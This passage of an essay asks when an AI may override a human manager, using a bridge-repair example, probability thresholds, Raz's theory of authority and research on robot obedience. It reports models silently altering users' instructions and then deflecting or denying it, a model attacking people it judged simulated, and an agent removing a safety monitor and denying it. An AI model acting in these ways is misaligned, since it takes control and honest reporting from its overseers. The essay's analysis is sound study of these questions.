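The rarity of what the AI reports matters much more. Suppose one girder in a hundred has a dangerous crack, and each party's accuracy is the same on cracked girders as on sound ones. The AI reports a crack in a girder that the manager thinks is sound. Among 10,000 girders, the AI will correctly report about 20 cracks that she denies, and wrongly report about 79 in girders that she correctly judges sound. The AI therefore has only a 20% chance of being right in this dispute, even though it is right in 96% of its disagreements with her about girders overall.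 Rare and alarming findings are the sort that might lead an AI to override somebody, so this seriously limits what a good record can justify. If a second, independent scan that was just as accurate also showed a crack, the AI's chance of being right would rise to 96%.

The formula supports the disputed-part condition in the simplest case. When the parties disagree about a single yes-or-no component and neither answer is especially likely beforehand, the AI is probably right if and only if it is the better judge of that component. With more than one disputed component, the condition can be too strict. Suppose the AI and the manager disagree about the girders and about whether the contractor will start on a Monday or a Tuesday. She is the better judge of the starting day, so the condition rules out an override, even though the day doesn't affect the choice. We could count only disagreements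 that would change the choice, but the cancelling errors are a problem for that version too, because the AI was better at both disputed components and still chose wrongly.

The whole-decision condition handles all these cases correctly because it directly compares how likely each decision is to be right. But nobody can look up those likelihoods, and the best evidence about them is often which part of the decision is in dispute. The disputed-part condition is therefore less useful as a separate requirement than as a way to estimate whether the AI's decision is better.

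### Raz on authority

Suppose the AI's decision is more likely to be right. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of how that could give one party authority over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes this account, the service conception, on which an authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. Under its central claim, the normal justification thesis, the AI in the bridge example would normally have authority over the manager if she would probably follow the reasons that already apply to her better by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself. Its directives would then replace her own reasons on the matter rather than being weighed alongside them.

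Authority of this kind binds only the people who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would. In the encyclopedia's example, a boss's instructions settle what an employee should do at work, even if the employee thinks another task would be more efficient, but they don't rule out the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Raz's theory therefore doesn't support requiring an AI to be better at every part of a decision. A doctor can have authority about a patient's medicine without knowing more than the patient about anything else.

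But the cancelling errors show that we have to apply the thesis with care, because better estimates alone don't guarantee that following the AI will improve what the manager does. The AI estimates the chance of failure better than she does, so it looks like an authority on that question. If she adopts its 12% but keeps her own figure for the loss, however, she stops repairing a bridge that she ought to repair. She does worse by her own reasons, so by Raz's test she shouldn't treat the AI's figure as binding in this case.

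Raz also allows that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well. In the encyclopedia's example, a team of government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose himself, but it would still be better for Alf to choose his own friends. The same may be true of choosing a present for a parent. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) therefore adds a condition of legitimate authority to the normal justification thesis: the matter must be one where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself.

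This exception may not cover the bridge. The manager is spending public money and deciding for other people, and the dairy farmer gains nothing from her deciding for herself. The exception fits the town better. Its residents may have good reason to decide for themselves whether they care more about the bridge or the library, even if somebody else would choose more wisely, because the answer partly determines what sort of town they live in. The manager acts for them, so that reason can also apply to her, even though the choice isn't a personal one.

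Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's thesis doesn't establish authority. Suppose a client would get richer by following a financial adviser's instructions than by making her own choices. She may be foolish to ignore the instructions, but she doesn't answer to the adviser for doing so, and the adviser has no standing to demand that she comply. *The Role of Authority* similarly objects that being able to play the part of an authority isn't enough to be one. Raz replies that his thesis establishes only that the subject has a duty to do as the authority directs, and that the authority needn't have any right in return.

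If Raz is right about that, his theory could show that the manager ought to follow the AI's directive to close the bridge. It doesn't follow that the AI may override her and close the bridge if she refuses, any more than a doctor may treat a patient who wrongly refuses a medicine. Some philosophers would add conditions even for the directive. Nathan Adams thinks that an authority must be sufficiently trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. An AI could be excellent at stress analysis and meet neither condition.

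Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, says of people with better judgment much what Lange says of AI: we should usually give their directives great weight but keep the right to decide. Himma accepts two extreme exceptions. I might reasonably surrender my judgment to an adviser if I knew that the adviser was infallible and sincere about my interests, or that I was completely incompetent to assess those interests myself. Second-guessing the adviser would then only do damage. So it also matters how much better the AI is. An AI that is right about girders 99% of the time may be close to the first exception on that one question. But the manager, who is right 80% of the time, is far from incompetent and can usually benefit from the AI's analysis without handing over the decision.

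### If the values are the principal's by right

When the manager has the right to decide the value component, the every-part condition forbids nearly every override worth making. Nearly all of the decisions involved include a value judgment, and greater accuracy can't make the AI better at a judgment that is the manager's to make. The condition forbids override even when the AI is nearly perfect at everything else, and even when the AI and the manager agree completely about values.

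A slightly weaker condition avoids this result by requiring the AI to be better at some component and no worse at any other. An AI that adopts the manager's own values is no worse than she is at the value component, just as Mill's officer is no worse a judge of what the walker wants. This condition would allow an AI to correct her about the girders, but not to act on a different view of how much the dairy matters.

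There is a good case for accepting the ban anyway. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that making the right decision isn't enough when someone exercises power over others. Only people with authority within the institution should exercise that power, because otherwise its members can't govern themselves together. The people subject to a decision should also be able to understand and contest it, and decision-makers should be removable if a review finds persistent misconduct. The council can question the manager in public and dismiss her. If the AI closes the road on its own initiative, the farmer may not know whom to complain to.

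A ban is also harder to misapply. Under the whole-decision condition, the AI would have to know how accurate it is in cases like this one, which components are in dispute, whether the manager's errors offset each other and how rare its finding is. A mistake about any of these could lead it to override her wrongly, and an AI that overestimates itself will think it meets the condition more often than one that doesn't. People may not catch the mistake. Lange warns that because an AI performs so well in general, people may assume it has already considered their reasons. He adds that it doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them to an error. He also thinks people who keep using their own judgment are less likely to lose their expertise. A manager who knows the AI can overrule her has less reason to keep using hers.

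One objection to the ban is that the every-part condition looks like a test of competence but could never be passed. If the AI can never override because the manager has the right to settle the values, its skill at facts, technique and local context is irrelevant. Anyone who wants a ban for the sake of self-government should defend it on that ground, and explain why a right to settle the values should also protect the manager's mistakes about the other parts.

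In some cases that is very hard to explain. Suppose the manager has decided to keep the bridge open. That night a girder breaks, and two separate sensors confirm it. A loaded lorry is approaching, nobody answers the telephone, and the AI can lower the barrier. The manager doesn't want the driver to die, so she and the AI don't disagree about values, but she is wrong about the girder. Under the ban, the AI must leave the barrier up, although Mill's officer would lower it.

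Mill's example also shows how unusual such cases are. The danger was certain, there was no time to give a warning, and nobody could doubt what the man wanted. When there is only a risk, Mill thinks the person facing it should judge whether it is worth taking, and others should only warn him. The manager's bridge is different because the drivers face the risk but she makes the decision, and she can't accept the risk for them. But a 0.4% chance of failure over a whole winter still leaves time to warn her, and to go to the council if she won't listen.

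Most of the harm from a ban therefore comes from emergencies, and the town can reduce it with a standing instruction to lower the barrier when the sensors show a broken girder. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* suggests that most people may be reluctant to give up important decisions to an AI completely, but even they could accept such an instruction. It wouldn't help in an emergency that nobody had foreseen, and a strict ban could then lead to a driver's death.

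## What the AI should do when it is better at only some parts

In most disagreements about the bridge, no one's life is in immediate danger and the AI has time to talk to the works manager, so it can use its better stress analysis without taking the decision from her. The most useful response depends on which component they disagree about.

### Responding to the part in dispute

The AI should first find out what the manager objects to, because it is nearly always right when they disagree about the girders and usually wrong when they disagree about local context.

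If they disagree about the girders, the AI should show her evidence she can check. Telling her only that the girders will weaken over the winter gives her nothing to check. It would be more useful to tell her that the inspector found 9 millimetres of sound steel where the drawings show 14, that the loads come from last October's traffic count, and that 11 millimetres of steel would have changed the recommendation. She can then send somebody out with a gauge. She may also remember that the road was half closed last October, so the count was too low.

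If the AI may lack local context, it should ask, preferably about something specific in the plan. "Is there any reason not to use the cheapest firm?" will probably prompt her to mention the abandoned job, whereas "Is there anything else I should know?" may not. If she distrusts a firm but can't explain why, the AI can still use her judgment.

Sometimes the AI is unsure what the manager intends. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report on the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes an example from the Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Placing the order would ignore the earlier request, and a flat refusal would make too much of it. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.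 Suppose the manager said in March that she never wanted to put off safety work again, and in October she decides to leave the bridge until next year. The AI can ask whether she means to make an exception.

OpenAI also wants its models to distinguish what a user has said from what they have inferred themselves. If the AI guesses from a map that the dairy has a second road, it should record this as a guess. Otherwise it may later assume that the manager told it about the road.

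If the AI and the manager disagree about values, the AI should state the trade-off: repairing now delays the library roof by a year, and waiting carries a 30% chance of a sudden closure. It can also give its opinion, but a recommendation alone might lead the manager to hand over the choice without noticing. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied 68,000 prompts from public collections and another 140,000 from 52 people who donated their chat histories. They found that people increasingly treat language models as authorities on subjective personal questions. The donors were often unaware that they did this, and unhappy when they saw the analysis. Those questions were about people's own lives, but a busy official could easily develop the same habit.

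The AI should decline if taking part would be seriously wrong, for instance if the manager wants a notice calling the bridge safe for lorries when the AI has good evidence that it isn't. It shouldn't decline merely because it disagrees. If it refused to draft the deferral because it would have chosen repair, it would be withholding help to pressure her.

### How sure the AI has to be before acting alone

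Suppose the town gains G from an override that is right and loses kG from one that is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected result of overriding is

pG − (1 − p)kG

This is above zero only if

p > k / (k + 1)

The threshold is 50% when k is 1, 80% when k is 4 and 99% when k is 99.

The value of k depends largely on how easily people can undo a mistake. Lowering the barrier for ten minutes does very little harm if the girder is sound, and saves a driver's life if it has broken. If k is 0.01, a 1% chance that the girder has broken is enough to justify lowering the barrier. Signing a contract with a firm that may abandon the job is much harder to undo, so the AI would need far better evidence.

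The formula treats a right override as free, but the manager may tell the AI less after it has overruled her, even if it was right. The town also loses some control over its own affairs. If every override has an extra cost of cG, the threshold becomes

p > (k + c) / (k + 1)

When k is 4 and c is 0.5, the AI has to be 90% likely to be right. When c is 1 or more, no level of accuracy is enough. Someone who wants to ban overrides for the sake of self-government could be claiming that c is nearly always at least 1, although they might object to treating the loss of self-government as a harm to weigh against others.

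The option to ask first raises the threshold further. Leaving c aside, suppose the delay costs a fraction d of the gain, and the manager changes her mind with probability r when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, she keeps to her decision and the town loses only the time. Asking is then worth rpG − dG, and overriding is better than asking only if

p > (k − d) / (k + 1 − r)

The table uses a k of 4 and a delay that costs a tenth of the gain.

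| Chance that she changes her mind when the AI is right | How likely the AI must be to be right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 97.5% |

The threshold rises because asking captures most of the gain when the AI is right and avoids nearly all of the loss when it is wrong. Overriding has an advantage only if the delay matters or the manager won't listen. If she never listens, asking wastes time, so the AI should compare overriding with doing nothing, which gives the original 80% threshold. The AI's fluency makes little difference to the threshold. If it talked her into a mistake in one out of five cases where it was wrong, the threshold would fall only from 95% to 94%.

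The AI can also ask the council, so the threshold for override can stay high even when the manager is stubborn. It drops back when a loaded lorry is approaching and nobody answers the telephone.

### Should robots be obedient?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study override with a formal model. At each step, a person orders a robot to do something and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the person to get what she prefers, but only she knows her preferences. The value of an action a is

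θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θₙφₙ(a)

The φs are features of the action, such as its price, and the θs are how much the person cares about each feature. The robot can see the features but has to learn the θs from her orders, which sometimes aren't the best ones for her. In the model, she gives better orders more often than worse ones, and β sets how random her choices are.

They define obedience as the probability that the robot does what the person has just ordered. The robot's autonomy advantage, Δ, is how much better its choices are than her orders on average:

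Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so it can't improve on her decisions. The optimal robot considers all the preferences she might have, weights each by how probable it is given her orders, and picks the action with the highest expected value. On average, it does at least as well as an obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational, meaning that she always gives the best order for her own preferences. The robot should always obey a rational person because her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her orders so far. If she makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns her preferences well enough to recognise those mistakes, and obeys only when her order is the best one. The robot has more to gain from disobeying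 a more erratic person, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

The theorem applies to a robot with a correct model of what the person might care about. For such a robot, it looks like a strong argument for override, since nobody is perfectly rational. The researchers also simulated robots with wrong models. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed.

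An AI that lacks local context can be in the same position as a robot with a missing feature. Suppose three firms offer to repair the bridge. One is cheap and can start at once, one is expensive and can't start for six months, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both. The manager chooses the third because it is the only one that finishes its jobs. An AI that knows only the prices and starting dates would conclude that she had made a mistake, because on those two features one of the other firms is always at least as good, whatever weight she gives to each.

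The AI should therefore treat an order that makes no sense to it as a sign that its own model may be incomplete. Milli and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Their simulated robots infer the preferences that would make the orders so far most likely, and such a robot obeys a first order if any preferences could justify it. A robot using the test obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, so it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary one when features were missing from its model and just as well when they weren't.

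The AI at the bridge could check how many of the manager's past decisions it can explain, but ten decisions may be too few. If reliability affects only one decision in ten, there is a 35% chance that it affected none of the ten.

The model also leaves out conversation. The robot can learn only from orders, so it can improve on the person's choices only by disobeying her. The manager's AI can tell her that a girder looks weak, and if she changes her mind, the town benefits without an override. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

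### Intelligent disobedience

Mirsky (2025), by contrast, argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that an AI limited to strict obedience is also limited in what it can contribute to a team. Her model is the guide dog, which refuses its handler's command to step into the road when a car is coming.

Mirsky describes five steps that she developed with Peter Stone. The AI keeps track of its standing goals, such as the handler's safety, and works out what the handler wants now. It then infers how the handler plans to get it and checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goals. If there is a conflict, the AI mediates by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. For example, the next turn on a route might be safe but lead to a crossing the handler can't manage. A guide robot that foresees this can suggest another route to the same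 place while there is still time.

Mirsky's account is closer to the case for restraint than its title suggests, because much of what she calls disobedience is refusal, not override. A guide dog refuses a command when it won't step into the road. It overrides its handler when it pulls them away from an obstacle, which Mirsky puts at a higher level of autonomy.

She also explains why machines that take control from people mostly do so in navigation. The goal there is clear, the rules are well defined and sensors give reliable information at once. Surgery, teaching and mental health care have more complicated goals and slower feedback, so she considers disobedience riskier there. Lowering a barrier in front of a lorry is much like navigation, unlike choosing between the bridge and the library. She recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, setting clear limits and leaving ultimate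 control with human designers. She warns that people could get around an AI's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey, and that an override can damage trust even when it turns out well.

One of her examples goes too far. In it, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may have dismissed it because the odd wording was deliberate, perhaps the result of weeks of negotiation.

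Some language models already do something similar. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as writing up negotiated payment terms. The models were supposed to write what the user wanted or keep any suggested changes separate. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or changed the instructions in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. In legal work, the rate was 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest. People may disagree about where ordinary drafting ends and weakening an instruction begins, but all the models had the same tasks.

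A silent override is worse than an open one. Suppose the manager wants a heavy penalty for late completion because of the contractor who walked off, and the AI softens the clause without telling her. She doesn't know they disagree, so she can't explain why she wanted the heavy penalty. The town may not find out about the change until the next contractor leaves.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

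Both companies want people to be able to stop and correct their models even when a model is sure it is right. Askell and colleagues rank this kind of safety above Claude's other ethical values for now, and don't want Claude to undermine appropriate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". In its October revision, OpenAI added a similar principle that no instruction in a conversation can change. According to 日本時事新聞, the principle requires the model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and to raise any disagreement with them through legitimate channels.

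Neither company asks its AI to obey users blindly. Askell and colleagues distinguish oversight of AI from doing whatever individual users say, so the works manager's authority over the bridge needs a justification beyond oversight. They give one when they tell Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". OpenAI's updated values include human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

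In an earlier explanation of its approach, OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, partly because it values human autonomy. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

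Some of these reasons will weaken as models improve, but others won't.

| Reason for restraint | Who gives it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI often has limited context | Askell and colleagues | People or records that supply the context |
| It can't always check a claim or consult anyone before acting | Askell and colleagues | Better access to evidence and colleagues |
| Imperfect training may have given it harmful values or mistaken views | Askell and colleagues | A reliable way for people to check its values and views |
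| Its judgment may be wrong even when it is confident | OpenAI | Proof that its confidence matches its accuracy |
| Users have the right to decide matters within their own purview | Askell and colleagues | No improvement in the AI |
| A company shouldn't settle moral questions for everyone through its models | OpenAI | No improvement in the AI |

The first two reasons are about weak components. They could stop applying without the AI becoming more intelligent, for example if it could read the council's correspondence and phone the dairy.

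The worry about training is different because a flaw in the AI's values could affect all of its judgments, including its judgment of when to override. Suppose 5% of models have such a flaw and override people ten times as often as sound models do. Sound models are right in 95% of their overrides and flawed ones in 30%. Flawed models would then make about a third of all overrides, and only 73% of overrides would be right, which is below the 80% threshold even though nearly all models are sound. Askell and colleagues therefore want people to be able to find such flaws before they spread. They expect the priority on oversight to apply during the current period, while people develop other safeguards.

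They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but favor rules where mistakes would be very harmful, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. All three conditions can apply to override. For example, a rival of the dairy might manipulate the AI by sending it false sensor readings to get the road closed.

The last two reasons in the table don't depend on the AI's ability, so they will still apply however good it becomes. But they justify less restraint than a general distrust of its judgment would, because they concern values, not technical questions such as whether a girder is broken.

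Critics have found fault with both documents. Mowshowitz thinks that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The lava cake example may be one of them, since a wrong answer would do the user very little harm. In a harder example, the AI would have strong evidence, its principal would refuse to change course, and a third party would be in danger.

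Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that a user can explicitly override, though he reports that an AI thought this changed nothing in practice. The change could matter to people like the dairy farmer, who is affected by the AI's actions but can't give it instructions. OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real even in what looks like a simulation. This is a sensible precaution because Claude Mythos 5 attacked people after reasoning that they were simulated. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action should count too.

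Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, and expects some of the topics to interest human readers less. Shany replies in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that this assumption is neither obvious nor explained. He thinks Anthropic should have made a version better suited to the public if it considers the document inaccessible to them. A manager who relies on an AI has good reason to want to know when it will refuse to help her.

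Models also don't always follow the documents. The silent changes AlShikh found are the opposite of the open objections Anthropic wants from Claude. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before revising the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

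### Does the AI know where it is weak?

Whether the AI should override the manager depends on how likely it is to be right, but the AI has only its own estimate of that. Even an estimate that is accurate on average can lead it to override too often. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of its disputes with the manager, but it estimates its chance of being right at 85% in a random half of them and 55% in the rest. Its estimates average 70%, which is correct. But with a threshold of 80%, it overrides her only when its estimate is too high. It expects to be right in 85% of its overrides but is right in only 70%. If k is 4, the average override loses the town half as much as a correct one gains.

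Recent models can miss serious faults when they check work, as GPT-6 Astra did with its own experiment and the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did with finished projects. But these mistakes don't show how often a model is right when it is 90% confident.

AlShikh's study suggests that models sometimes have useful information about themselves that they don't volunteer. When he challenged Claude about 65 of its silent changes over four turns, it explicitly admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. A model under repeated pressure may admit to things just to be agreeable, so the admissions don't prove that it knew what it was doing when it wrote the draft. But they are a good reason to have the AI compare its draft with the instructions and list every difference before the manager reads it.

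An AI probably knows its weaknesses better in some parts of a decision than in others, because it gets much better feedback on some parts. A load test can show that its stress analysis was wrong. But if it recommends a contractor and the manager picks another, it may never learn that its choice would have been a disaster. It could therefore be well calibrated about girders but badly calibrated about contractors, and a single figure for its overall calibration wouldn't show the difference.

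The town shouldn't rely on the AI's own estimate. It could record each dispute, the component involved and, where possible, who turned out to be right. But the record would have to be long. An AI that is right in exactly 80% of disputes has an 11% chance of being right ten times in a row, and the chance doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches 14. For the 97.5% threshold, which applies when the manager always listens to good arguments, the run would have to reach about 120.

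A town with one bridge will never have that many disputes about it. The AI's developer could combine records from many towns. This would help a great deal with girders, since steel corrodes much the same way everywhere, but much less with local context, because a good record in other towns wouldn't show whether the AI had heard about this council's telephone call.
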